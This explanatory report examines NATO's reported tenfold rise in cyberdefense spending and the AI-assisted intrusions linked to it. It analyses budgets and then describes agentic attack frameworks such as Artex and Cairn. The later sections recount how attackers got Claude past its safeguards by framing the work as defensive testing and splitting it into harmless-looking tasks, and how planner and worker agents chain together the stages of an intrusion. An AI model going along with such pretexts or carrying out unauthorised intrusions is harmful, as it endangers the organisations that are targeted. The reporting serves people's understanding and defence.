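# NATO's tenfold rise in cyberdefense spending and the AI-assisted attacks behind it (December 2026)

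## What NATO said in December 2026, and which networks it defends

NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, depends heavily on computer networks to pass orders, share intelligence, and move troops and supplies. The alliance owns some of these networks, but its member governments and private companies own many more. Cyberdefense means keeping intruders out of such systems, finding the ones who get in, and keeping the systems running during an attack. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Cyber Coalition 2025* (2025), NATO faces hostile activity every day, from phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, to sophisticated espionage.

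On December 2, 2026, DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) reported in the American trade publication Nextgov that NATO's cyberdefense spending had risen tenfold, that threats involving AI were growing, and that the alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Their article, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*, ran in the sister publication Defense One an hour later.

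The headline attributes the first two claims, on spending and on threats, to a NATO official. It gives no starting year for the tenfold rise, no amounts, and no definition of cyberdefense spending, so on its own it shows only that the official described the increase as tenfold. Which spending the figure might include depends partly on who the official was.

### The official behind the figure

The official was most likely Dylan Browne, who runs the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which builds, operates and defends the alliance's own networks. NCIA published a farewell message in which its departing head named Browne as successor, and EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) gives Browne's title as general manager. The evidence that Browne was the official is thin. The story's lead photograph has "Browne" in its file name in both publications,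 and Browne's job fits the subject, but neither fact confirms the identification.

Where the tenfold figure was given is even less certain. The Nextgov story carries the tag "aws", for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the company's annual re:Invent conference was under way in Las Vegas that same week. Security was a main theme, and Amazon and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced closer work on it there. The tag could reflect a NATO official speaking at or around the conference, or just a passing mention of Amazon as a supplier. Browne had also spoken in public two weeks earlier at NATO Edge, an event that NCIA held in İzmir, Türkiye. According to EconoTimes, Browne urged faster adoption of military technology there and said that NATO's leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models. Nothing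 connects the tenfold figure with that event.

Other outlets cited a second NATO official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the alliance's Assistant Secretary General for Cyber and Digital Transformation. On December 5, InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) ("NATO brings in OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyberthreats") reported Ellermann-Kingombe's views alongside a tenfold rise in annual spending, from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The Ukrainian site took the remarks from the news agency UNN, which took them from the Turkish outlet Harici. The article gives the spending figures in its own voice and doesn't quote Ellermann-Kingombe on them, though the official may well have supplied them.

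Both officials may have given the figure, perhaps from a common NATO briefing. It may also be that only one of them did, and that a writer somewhere along the chain to Kyiv took the number from the American headline, which was three days old when the Ukrainian article appeared. The two accounts therefore can't be counted as independent confirmations. The speaker's identity matters because the head of NCIA might mean what that agency spends or contracts for, while an assistant secretary general might mean everything the alliance pays for in common.

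Ellermann-Kingombe's remarks about the threat are better attested, and more specific than the headline's "AI threats grow". The official said that in the past, years could pass between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that exploited it, but that with AI this time could shrink to hours or even minutes. According to InternetUA, the official named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the main sources of danger. The Russian state outlet RT carried the same remark about time a day earlier and credited it to the news site Rapporteur.

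RT's *В НАТО оценили рост уязвимости альянса перед кибератаками* (2026) ("NATO assesses its growing vulnerability to cyberattacks") quotes Ellermann-Kingombe as saying that the interval can now "potentially" fall to a few hours, which describes a possibility rather than a measured average. The article's opening sentence omits this qualification and states that AI is already cutting response time to minutes.

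The claim that NATO uses AI on its own systems has the most support from other sources. RT, again following Rapporteur, reported that the alliance had spent the past year introducing advanced models to test its systems and train its specialists. RT is a Russian state outlet and an unreliable source on NATO, but Western trade reporting from November supports the claim. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reported that this work was using up to 300 billion tokens a month from OpenAI's models. (AI companies measure use in tokens, which are fragments of text, often short words.) That volume suggests routine work rather than a demonstration.

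### Where the American and Canadian intrusions come in

The December 2 story also mentions intrusions in the United States and Canada in which attackers used AI, but its subheadings don't show that the NATO official cited them as the reason for the spending. Nextgov's subheading says Canadian and U.S. officials are confronting such intrusions while NATO searches its own systems. The subheading of Defense One's version, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026), states more flatly that AI played a part in recent penetrations of both countries' systems. Neither subheading attributes its statement to the official, and the Ukrainian and Russian accounts of what Ellermann-Kingombe said don't mention the intrusions.

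The reporters evidently paired the spending with the recent intrusions because the intrusions are timely examples of the threat. It is unclear whether the official made the same connection. The intrusions would be a weak explanation for the spending anyway, because governments agree NATO's budgets in advance, and a rise from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year must have begun well before the break-ins.

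### How an intrusion works

What follows uses a few terms from computer security, which an imaginary case can explain. Suppose a defense ministry has a public web server, a computer that anyone on the internet can reach, where contractors upload their bids. An outside company made the software that receives the files. The software is supposed to accept only documents, but its programmers forgot one check, and a file with a specially built name can make the server run commands hidden inside it.

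The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. It may do no harm for years. At the Las Vegas conference, Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, said that the technology industry logged 18,000 new vulnerabilities in all of 2020 and now logs about that many every month, as Mzekandaba reported. Garman's company sells security services, and many logged flaws are minor or affect software that few people run. Still, even a careful ministry can't examine every entry by hand.

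An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability. Here it could be a short program that builds the harmful file, uploads it and opens a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the ministry's server. Even after finding that a check was missing, skilled people used to need a good deal of time to write a program that reliably took advantage of it. Ellermann-Kingombe's remark about years shrinking to hours referred to this step.

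The company that made the upload software can fix the flaw by adding the check and sending its customers an update, called a patch. If attackers use the flaw before the company has issued a patch, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it. Until there is a patch, the ministry can only switch off uploads or watch the server closely. Once there is one, the ministry's staff still have to learn of it, test that it doesn't break anything else, and install it. The exposure window is the period when an exploit exists and the patch isn't installed, during which anyone who has the exploit can get in.

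The ministry can also look for the flaw before its enemies do by running a penetration test, in which it authorizes people to attack its systems and report what they find. The testers might upload files with strange names, notice that one makes the server misbehave, and run a harmless command to prove the flaw is real. The proof matters because automatic scanners often raise false alarms, which security staff call false positives. A scanner might flag the server only because its version number is old, even though an administrator turned off the upload function months ago. If a list contains hundreds of false positives, staff can miss the one finding that needs attention.

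An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that is given a goal and a set of tools and carries out a series of steps to reach the goal. To get into the ministry's server, an agent would scan it, read the results, identify the upload software and try uploading a file. If that failed, it would read the error message, change the file and try again. A person doesn't have to direct each step, so one operator can run many agents at the same time. Attackers and authorized testers can use agents in the same way, but they differ in whether they have permission and in what they do once they are inside. NATO staff built and deployed agents with help from OpenAI in a November 2026 exercise, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026).

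### Whose server it is

Who has to find and repair the flaw depends on who owns the server. If the server is in one of NATO's own headquarters or commands, it is part of the alliance networks and NCIA is responsible. The agency buys the equipment, runs the services, and monitors the networks around the clock from its security center in Mons, Belgium. The money comes from common funding, the budgets all members pay into for NATO's own staff, networks and facilities.

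NCIA is a service provider rather than a command. The civilian headquarters, where Ellermann-Kingombe works, handles policy. The generals who rely on the networks sit in the military command structure, which has its own cyber staff. A member of that staff, Major General Rainer Beck, is deputy chief of staff for cyberspace at the command that runs NATO's operations. He said in the same round of reporting, as relayed by RT, that complete protection in cyberspace is impossible.

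The allies agreed to launch an integrated cyberdefense center at NATO's military headquarters to bring these groups closer together, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Its task is to give commanders a single picture of threats and weaknesses, including weaknesses in privately owned systems that their operations need. In the example, NCIA would patch the server. The center would check whether a port through which NATO plans to ship tanks runs the same upload software and, if so, warn the commander relying on it.

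Each ally protects its own government networks with its own staff, laws and money, so the defense ministry server in the example is a national responsibility. NATO has no authority to go into a ministry's systems and repair them. A Canadian ministry would turn to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and a civilian agency in Washington would turn to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If a government asks for help, NATO can pass technical details of the attack to other members, arrange support from specialists elsewhere in the alliance, or send a small team. The allies practice this cooperation every year in an exercise called Cyber Coalition. The 2026 edition, which had just ended when Ellermann-Kingombe's remarks appeared, drew about 1,300 people from 29 NATO and partner countries, including Ukraine, according to InternetUA. Whether an attack on one member could call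 for a joint response under Article 5, the treaty's collective defense clause, is a separate and largely political decision.

National spending is also separate from spending on NATO's own networks. In 2025 the allies promised to raise their defense spending to 5 percent of their economic output within a decade. Of that, 3.5 percentage points are for core defense and 1.5 for indirect spending, which includes cybersecurity, The Record reported. That money stays in national budgets, so a country can meet its target without adding anything to the defense of NATO's networks.

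The third possible owner is a company, which NATO's officials have lately found the most awkward case. On November 18, 2026, member governments and industry leaders met at headquarters for the alliance's annual Cyber Defence Conference to discuss how digital systems underpin collective defense and how to keep them working when they matter most (NATO, 2026). The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reported from the event that the alliance increasingly depends on commercial infrastructure outside military control to communicate, move forces and sustain operations. NCIA can't patch a telephone company's server, and often the host government can't either. Ellermann-Kingombe said at the conference that allies and companies should practice "realistically" how they would set priorities, share information and lend each other extra capacity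 in a crisis.

The owner of a network is responsible for repairing it, but a break-in can harm others too. A ministry holds copies of NATO documents, and its staff regularly exchange messages with NATO headquarters, so an intruder who came in through the upload page could learn a good deal about the alliance without touching any of NATO's own machines. This is one reason NATO is interested in break-ins at members' networks. Even a tenfold increase in spending on NATO's own networks would not patch the ministry's server.

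## What the tenfold rise in spending counts

InternetUA's article gives the only public amounts for the tenfold rise, from "tens" to "hundreds" of millions of dollars a year. Taken literally, that could mean a rise from $10 million to $100 million, or from $90 million to $900 million. Spending $100 million a year would be modest by NATO's standards, while $900 million would be more than the annual cost of NATO's headquarters and civilian staff.

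These amounts can be traced back only as far as the Turkish outlet Harici. The headline by DiMolfetta and Konkel gives only the multiple, and RT's summary of the Rapporteur article has no spending figure. InternetUA doesn't name the budget or the starting year, or make clear whether NATO has paid the money or only set it aside. It does call the spending "annual". If that is accurate, the tenfold rise doesn't come from comparing one year's costs with the total cost of a long program.

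The currency matters least. NATO keeps its common budgets in euros, so the dollar amounts are probably conversions, but exchange rates can shift such a comparison by perhaps a fifth, which is small next to a factor of ten.

### How NATO's members pay for things together

Common funding consists of three budgets, and members contribute to them under an agreed formula based on the size of their economies. The civil budget pays for the headquarters in Brussels and its international staff. The military budget pays for the command structure, exercises and missions, and for running and maintaining jointly owned equipment. The third budget, the NATO Security Investment Programme, pays for large purchases and construction, such as communications systems, air bases and fuel pipelines.

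According to NATO, a board of national representatives recommends a spending ceiling each year for the following year, and planning figures for the four years after that. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body, approves the ceilings in the summer and finalizes the next year's civil and military budgets in December.

A cyberdefense project can draw on all three budgets. NATO's *2025-2029 Common Funding Resource Plan* (2024) roughly estimates that the new integrated cyberdefense center would need €10 million from the investment program, €9.5 million from the military budget and €0.5 million from the civil budget in 2025. Counting only the military budget would leave out more than half of that estimate.

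NATO (2025) set a ceiling of €5.3 billion for the three budgets together for 2026, then fixed the civil budget at €528.2 million and the military budget at €2.42 billion. That leaves about €2.35 billion for the investment program, assuming the other two budgets used their full shares of the ceiling.

| Budget (€ million) | 2025 ceiling | 2026, as planned in 2024 | 2026, as agreed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
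| Civil | 462.5 | 518.2 | 528.2 |
| Military | 2,317.7 | 2,773.5 | 2,420 |
| Investment program | 1,722.5 | 2,207.5 | about 2,350 (remainder) |
| Total | 4,502.7 | 5,499.2 | up to 5,300 |

Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO agrees to nearly $3B military budget for 2026* converts the civil budget to $623 million, or about $1.18 to the euro. At that rate, $100 million is 1.6 percent of the 2026 total, $500 million is 8 percent, and $900 million is more than 14 percent. All of these are possible for an organization that depends on its networks as heavily as NATO does. Most of any sum in the hundreds of millions would have to come from the military budget and the investment program, because the civil budget is too small to supply it.

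The size of the total also depends on what counts as cyberdefense. Software that detects intruders clearly counts, but a new encrypted network is harder to classify, because NATO would need some network anyway and encryption is only part of the price. The 2024 plan gives no total for cyberdefense, but it shows how much money such choices could affect. The projects already approved under the investment program came to €5.65 billion for 2025 through 2030, and the plan attributes the majority of the forecast spending to communications and information systems. If "majority" means more than half, those systems account for at least €470 million a year on average.

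So a broad definition could reach hundreds of millions a year from network purchases alone, while a narrow one might stay in the tens of millions. If the official compared a narrow count from an early year with a broad count from 2026, part of the tenfold rise would come from the change in definition. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is an easy mistake to make because security went from a separate product to a built-in feature of most systems over this period.

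### Money planned, contracted and spent

A government body can report a project's cost as the amount it plans to spend, the value of the contracts it has signed, or the amount it has paid so far. These amounts can differ greatly in long projects.

Suppose NATO paid €30 million last year for its old monitoring system and this year signs a ten-year, €300 million contract for a new one. The full €300 million counts as committed this year, but NATO still pays only about €30 million a year. Comparing last year's payments with this year's commitments would show a tenfold rise, even though annual payments hadn't changed.

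Plans can be just as misleading, because governments revise them. In July 2024 NATO expected a military budget of about €2.77 billion for 2026, but the allies agreed on €2.42 billion, about €350 million less. Because revisions can be this large, a cyberdefense total taken from an old plan could be badly out of date.

Cyberdefense spending can rise quickly without a matching increase in NATO's common funding, because NATO can use money budgeted for other things. For example, the request for the cyberdefense center's €20 million for 2025 came too late for the normal budget process. NATO's resource board judged that the cost could be covered by unspent money from earlier military budgets and changes in priorities.

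The €20 million estimate for the center covered only setting up one new body, and NATO was already paying to defend its networks in other ways. That makes it a poor baseline for the tenfold rise, even though ten times €20 million is €200 million, which falls within the reported range.

NATO's 2012 contract to upgrade its computer incident response center, which monitors alliance networks for break-ins, also can't establish how much NATO spent in any one year. The work took more than a year, and the contract, which was with outside companies, didn't cover the cost of NATO's own staff. But the contract was worth tens of millions of euros, which fits the lower end of InternetUA's account and makes it plausible that NATO was spending tens of millions a year at some point in the 2010s.

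### Why the start year matters

A tenfold rise over three years requires much faster growth than one over fourteen. The steady yearly growth rate for a tenfold rise over *n* years is the *n*th root of 10, minus 1. Over three years the root is about 2.15, so spending grows by 115 percent a year. A budget of $40 million would grow to $86 million after one year, $186 million after two, and $400 million after three. The same rise requires growth of 58 percent a year over five years, or 26 percent a year over ten.

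The table takes 2026 as the final year. Its last column shows how much of the tenfold rise would have happened since 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Start year | Growth per year | Rise since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 115% | all of it (tenfold since 2023) |
| 2021 | 58% | 6.3-fold |
| 2016 | 26% | 2.5-fold |
| 2012 | 18% | 1.9-fold |

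Actual spending grows less evenly than this, since one large contract can double a small budget in a year. How much of the rise AI could explain still depends largely on the start year. If the count begins in 2023, the whole rise took place while language models were spreading and improving, so AI could be the main cause. If it begins in 2016, when NATO declared cyberspace a domain of military operations, spending would already have been about four times its starting level by 2022. AI could not have caused that part of the rise in the way officials now describe, because the language models of that time couldn't carry out an intrusion.

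NATO's ceiling for all common funding rose by about 18 percent between 2025 and 2026, from €4.5 billion to €5.3 billion. NATO (2026) then raised it to as much as €6.5 billion for 2027, another 23 percent. If cyberdefense spending has risen tenfold since 2012, its average annual growth has been about the same as the growth in common funding in 2026. That would be a large increase over a long time, but it wouldn't show that NATO had recently singled out cyberdefense. A tenfold rise since 2021 or 2023 would be much faster than the recent growth in common funding and would need its own explanation.

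The tenfold rise seems most likely to be measured from a year between 2016 and 2021. Officials who want to show progress often count from a year when their organization took the problem less seriously, and NATO had several such years. A tenfold rise in only three years would also require spending to more than double each year. Any organization would struggle to spend that money well, because it would have to hire specialists, clear them to handle secrets and run competitions for contracts. This is a guess based on how such budgets usually work, and an official answer could prove it wrong.

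### What members spend at home

The tenfold figure almost certainly excludes what the 32 members spend on their own cyberdefense. Divided equally among them, even $900 million would be only $28 million each, too little to protect the government and military networks of a large country. The UK Defence Journal pointed out in its report on the 2027 ceilings that common funding is a small fraction of allied defense spending.

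The allies pledged much larger sums at their summit in The Hague in June 2025, when they agreed to raise defense and security spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Of the 5 percentage points, 3.5 are for core defense, mainly troops, weapons and operations. The other 1.5 are for what the German broadcaster DW describes as security-related investments, such as civil preparedness, innovation, critical infrastructure and the defense industry. The Record places cybersecurity in this second part, although a military cyber command would presumably count as core defense.

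For an ally with an economy of €1 trillion, the 1.5 percent alone comes to €15 billion a year, nearly three times the 2026 ceiling for all of NATO's common funding. If it put 2 percent of the €15 billion into cybersecurity, it would spend €300 million, about as much as the whole alliance may be spending on cyberdefense through common funding.

NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (July 2026) projected that in 2026, nine years before the deadline, five allies would meet the 3.5 percent guideline and 17 would meet the 1.5 percent guideline. It also found that European allies and Canada had raised their core defense spending by nearly 20 percent in 2025.

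The large increase in the number of countries meeting the 1.5 percent guideline fits a criticism made before NATO agreed to it. During the negotiations, the Ukrainian news site 112.ua relayed a Bloomberg report that a broad interpretation of defense spending would make the target easier to reach. The proposals covered critical infrastructure, intelligence agencies and space activities, and some countries wanted to add counterterrorism. Governments were already paying for most of these things, so a finance ministry could get closer to the target by relabeling existing spending.

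The argument for a broad definition is that NATO depends on civilian and commercial systems it doesn't own. An attack on a port's booking system could delay tanks as much as an attack on an army's own computers, so a government that pays to secure the port is contributing to defense. A narrow definition would push governments to spend on military networks and neglect the civilian ones those networks rely on.

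That is a good reason to include civilian cybersecurity, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about relabeling. The 17 allies may have raised their spending since the summit, or they may already have been spending that much. Either way, the figures don't show how much went to cyberdefense, since a country can meet the guideline mostly by spending on bridges and railways. The July figures are poor evidence of a boom in national cyberdefense spending, and they don't bear directly on the tenfold rise in NATO's own spending.

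### How much of the rise AI can explain

InternetUA describes threats from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as one of the reasons for the increase in spending. These countries' hackers were attacking Western governments long before they had language models to help them. The headlines mention the increase alongside the growing threat from AI, but that doesn't show that AI caused it.

The timing of NATO's decisions is also evidence against AI as the main cause. According to an earlier NATO resource plan, the allies decided at their Brussels summit in June 2021 to adjust and broaden the use of common funding, and at Madrid in June 2022 they committed to increasing that funding gradually. The plan included digital and cyber capabilities among the uses of the money. ChatGPT came out five months after the Madrid summit. By July 2024 NATO was already planning to more than triple its investment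 program, from €1.7 billion in 2025 to €5.8 billion in 2030. Governments therefore laid the basis for much of the growth in common funding before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work.

Russia's war on Ukraine is a better-supported explanation for the rise than AI-assisted attacks. NATO linked its funding decisions to the invasion when it announced the 2024 plan. NATO's *2025 Military Budget Recommendations* (2024) follow the alliance's 2022 Strategic Concept, which the allies adopted four months after the invasion began. The 2024 plan also includes direct costs of the war. NATO's new command for assistance and training to Ukraine, a late addition for 2025, needed about €90 million, more than four times as much as the cyberdefense center.

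The invasion can't explain everything, because the Brussels decision came eight months before it. But relations with Russia had been bad since it annexed Crimea in 2014, so the earlier decision may reflect the same conflict. The war may also have driven up common funding as a whole while something else determined cyberdefense's share. The documents are much better evidence of a link between Russia and the overall growth than between Russia and any particular sum for cyberdefense.

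NATO's move to cloud computing probably accounts for part of the rise too. An organization that makes this move rents computers and storage from a company such as Amazon instead of running everything itself, and for a time it has to secure both the old and the new systems. Security that used to be included in the price of a server may also now appear in the accounts as a separate yearly subscription. NATO's contracts with cloud companies make this a reasonable explanation, but its published budgets don't show how much money is involved.

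There is less direct evidence that old equipment adds to the total. When the 2024 plan mentions obsolescence, it refers to NATO's surveillance force and the buildings of its school in Oberammergau, Germany. The large share of investment money for communications systems suggests that NATO is replacing old networks, and old software often costs more to defend because its makers have stopped issuing patches. How much of the cyberdefense total comes from old equipment is unknown.

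NATO's direct purchases of AI probably make up a small part of a total in the hundreds of millions. At Zorz's figure of up to 300 billion tokens a month, a full year at the peak would cost about $7 million at an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens, or $36 million at $10. That is roughly 2 to 9 percent of annual spending, if annual spending is around $400 million. The estimate leaves out NATO's other AI suppliers and the staff who check the results and repair the flaws.

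AI may have a larger indirect effect. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, NATO needs more people on duty at night and faster ways to install patches. Both cost money whether or not the defenders use AI. Ellermann-Kingombe said in Warsaw earlier in 2026 that NATO had spent years strengthening its cyber protection and that the challenge was now moving faster, according to the Polish broadcaster TVP World. On that account, the buildup was well under way before AI made it more urgent.

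The allies had settled the 2026 budgets by December 2025, so that urgency could affect 2026 spending only if NATO moved money between projects. The allies had a better opportunity to respond to AI when they approved the 2027 ceiling in July 2026. NATO's announcement of the ceiling cited military readiness, command and control, and support for Ukraine, but did not mention AI or cyberdefense. Because the announcement was short, it is only weak evidence about where the extra money will go.

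AI is therefore unlikely to explain most of a tenfold rise that ended in 2026, unless the starting year was very recent. It could easily explain a larger share of the spending NATO adds from 2027 on. It could also explain much more of the tenfold rise if the official's figure included money planned for future years. NATO could settle much of this by publishing its cyberdefense total for each year, using the same definition throughout and listing money planned, contracted and spent separately.

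## Artex, Cairn and other AI tools used in the attacks

Artex, the best-known AI attack tool of late 2026, did not exist when NATO's members settled their 2026 budgets in December 2025. Its author released it in July 2026, and within four months the FBI, Microsoft and Google had all warned that attackers were using it or similar programs.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls these programs agentic offensive frameworks. They direct AI agents through the stages of a computer intrusion. The agency's November 30 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), lists five: Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI.

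### How the frameworks work

Artex has no language model of its own, so the operator connects one from an outside provider. The framework supplies the rest, including ordinary security-testing programs for its agents to run and a web console where the operator follows their progress. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning dated November 13, the operator states a goal in everyday language and the framework turns it into commands that specialized agents carry out. The FBI and CISA call these "super intelligence" agents. The term appears to be the US government's new wording for AI, and it doesn't mean the models are smarter than people.

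*Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) explains that some of the agents plan and others do the work. Suppose an attacker wants the internal email of the defense ministry with the flawed upload page. A planning agent would split that goal into smaller tasks, such as listing the ministry's public machines and searching public code for passwords employees had left there. Worker agents would take one task each and report back. If one reported that the upload page reacted oddly to a file name, the planner could drop the less promising tasks and assign more workers to that page. Once a worker got into the web server, the planner would revise the plan again to get from there to the email.

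The agents differ from older automated scanners mainly in that they adjust later attempts to what they have learned, while the scanners run much the same checks on every target. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* (2026), by the penetration-testing company TrustedSec, attributes the frameworks' results to persistence and to the number and breadth of their attempts. An agent that can make hundreds of mediocre attempts and learn from them doesn't need to be highly skilled.

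The security company Check Point got a rare look inside attackers' own consoles. Its report *Inside ARTEX* (2026) says that attackers could set an objective and leave AI agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities and pursue the objective, often with very little human involvement. A person still has to choose the objective, and presumably decides what to do with any stolen data.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

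A group of hackers had built something similar a year before Artex. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers were Chinese and state-sponsored. They divided the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

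At the time this looked exceptional. That same month Google used the phrase "still nascent" for malware that queries a language model while it runs. By May 2026 it was describing attackers as shifting toward agents. ITPro's *'We can assume that all threat actors are using AI'* describes a case Google reported in September, in which attackers' agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords, all in under six hours.

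The biggest change since the Anthropic case is that more people can run such a campaign. The hackers of 2025 had to build their own framework, and they depended on an American company that could monitor them and close their accounts. Artex's users can download a finished framework and choose the model. The FBI lists Claude and OpenAI's GPT among the models that work with it, but says Chinese models are the most common on attackers' systems, above all DeepSeek's low-cost Flash family. It attributes their popularity to capability, price and a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the job as a penetration test. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of many of its models, so an attacker with enough hardware can run one privately, and no provider can cut off access.

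The number of targets has grown too. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes a campaign by Vapor Panda, a China-linked group. Follow-on activity was confirmed inside the systems of nine of the more than 200 targets, or less than 5 percent. The true number of break-ins may be higher, since some victims may not have noticed them, but the number of organizations targeted is still a poor measure of damage.

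### How a penetration-testing tool reached attackers

Artex's author uses the name Autumn-27 and writes in Chinese. The FBI reports that Autumn-27 put the program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and described it as a tool for authorized tests within agreed limits. Attackers were using it by August, and Autumn-27 withdrew it on October 8. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes Autumn-27's statement that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent" and that Artex would become closed-source.

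There was no obvious way to build the tool for testers only, because software can't reliably check whether the owner of a system has agreed to a test. Criminals had misused penetration-testing products such as Cobalt Strike for years before AI agents existed, but the newer tools do more of the work themselves. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such tools lower the skill an attacker needs, because they can link the steps of an intrusion.

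A small company that can't afford professional testers could use a published tool like this to find its own weaknesses, and defenders can study the code to learn how to recognize the tool. But defenders benefit only after they have set it up, run it and fixed what it finds, while an attacker can use it the day it appears. The first Artex attacks the FBI knows of came about a month after the tool's release, which left very little time for defenders to adopt it.

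Withdrawing the code did not stop it from spreading. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day and had nearly 18,500 stars (user bookmarks) by November 24, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The FBI estimates that the original received 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks. Commercial versions also exist. Faisal reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of Artex in November without explaining its connection to Autumn-27. Faisal writes for a small Pakistani technology site, so this claim needs better support.

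Researchers counted every Artex console visible on the public internet between June 1 and November 24 and found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week, The Hacker News reports.

Artex was becoming famous around the time its code was withdrawn and might have spread just as fast if the code had stayed up, so these figures don't show that the withdrawal backfired. The figure of 8,427 is a count of internet addresses, not attackers. A console that moved to another server counts twice, and many consoles belong to researchers and authorized testers. The typical console was reachable for only eight days, which would fit a curious programmer trying the tool as well as an attacker who changes servers often. But the count misses every console hidden from the public internet, and a careful attacker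 would hide theirs.

Much less is known about Cairn's origins. It was online before June, so it is older than Artex, and Google describes it as open source. Neither CISA's alert nor the press accounts of Google's and Amazon's findings name its author or the models that attackers connect to it. The FBI's findings about DeepSeek concern Artex and may not apply to Cairn.

### What CISA and the FBI reported

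CISA's alert is the strongest evidence that attackers have used these frameworks against governments. The agency says that by November it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving them at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA helps victims clean up after break-ins, so it has presumably examined some of the affected systems itself.

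The alert doesn't name the victims, specify which framework attackers used in which incident, or attribute any of the attacks to a country or group. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached this way. The alert's statement that the frameworks increase the number of organizations attacked is partly an inference, because nobody can observe how many the same attackers would have reached without them, but it is reasonable given how much of the work the agents do.

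The FBI's warning gives more detail, but the bureau footnotes most of its main findings, which suggests that it compiled the warning largely from research others had already published. For example, its figure of more than 1,600 exposed Artex consoles is almost certainly Check Point's count of 1,608, reported eight days earlier.

The FBI also says that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. This may well be true, but the best-documented users so far are experienced groups. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six in its summary, including Salt Typhoon, and says they used Artex to speed up work they were already doing. Evidence that novices are breaking into well-defended organizations would be more alarming, but it is harder to find.

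### What Microsoft, Google and Amazon found

Microsoft first connected Artex to China in October, while investigating a group it calls Storm-0940. The group has been active since 2021 and had broken into government, aerospace, defense and other organizations since September. Microsoft blamed it for an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Intruders who get into such a supplier can try to reach its customers too. Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group had gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations".

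Accounts of the damage to ConnectWise's customers differ. The FBI says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which are customers' separate areas within a cloud service. Faisal, summarizing Microsoft, describes attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants. The attackers probably tried to reach that many customers and may have got into far fewer. Faisal's version fits better with Microsoft's statement that most of the targeting failed, and the FBI, normally the better source, cites someone else's research for this figure.

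On November 25 Microsoft added that two Chinese state-backed groups, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, had taken up Artex. US agencies believe that Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024 (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*). Microsoft runs email and cloud services for a large share of the world's organizations, so it can see suspicious sign-ins directly and is well placed to recognize Artex's activity. The link to the Chinese state is an inference. Such inferences usually rest on years of evidence about a group's servers, habits and choice of victims, which outsiders can't easily check.

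Anyone can download Artex, so its use alone is almost no evidence of who is behind an attack. About 80 percent of the consoles with a readable title had a Chinese interface, but that shows only which version the operator installed. Attribution may become harder if many groups use the same framework, because the agents' behavior will partly hide the habits of the people directing them.

Google's evidence on Cairn comes from its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google saw open-source frameworks, including Cairn and PentAGI, in activity "targeting" one aerospace organization in the United States and others across Asia. That wording could cover a failed attempt. But DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*,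 calls it an intrusion, and Greig's December article refers to intrusions at aerospace companies, so there was probably at least one break-in. Otto and Greig don't report who the attackers were or what they took.

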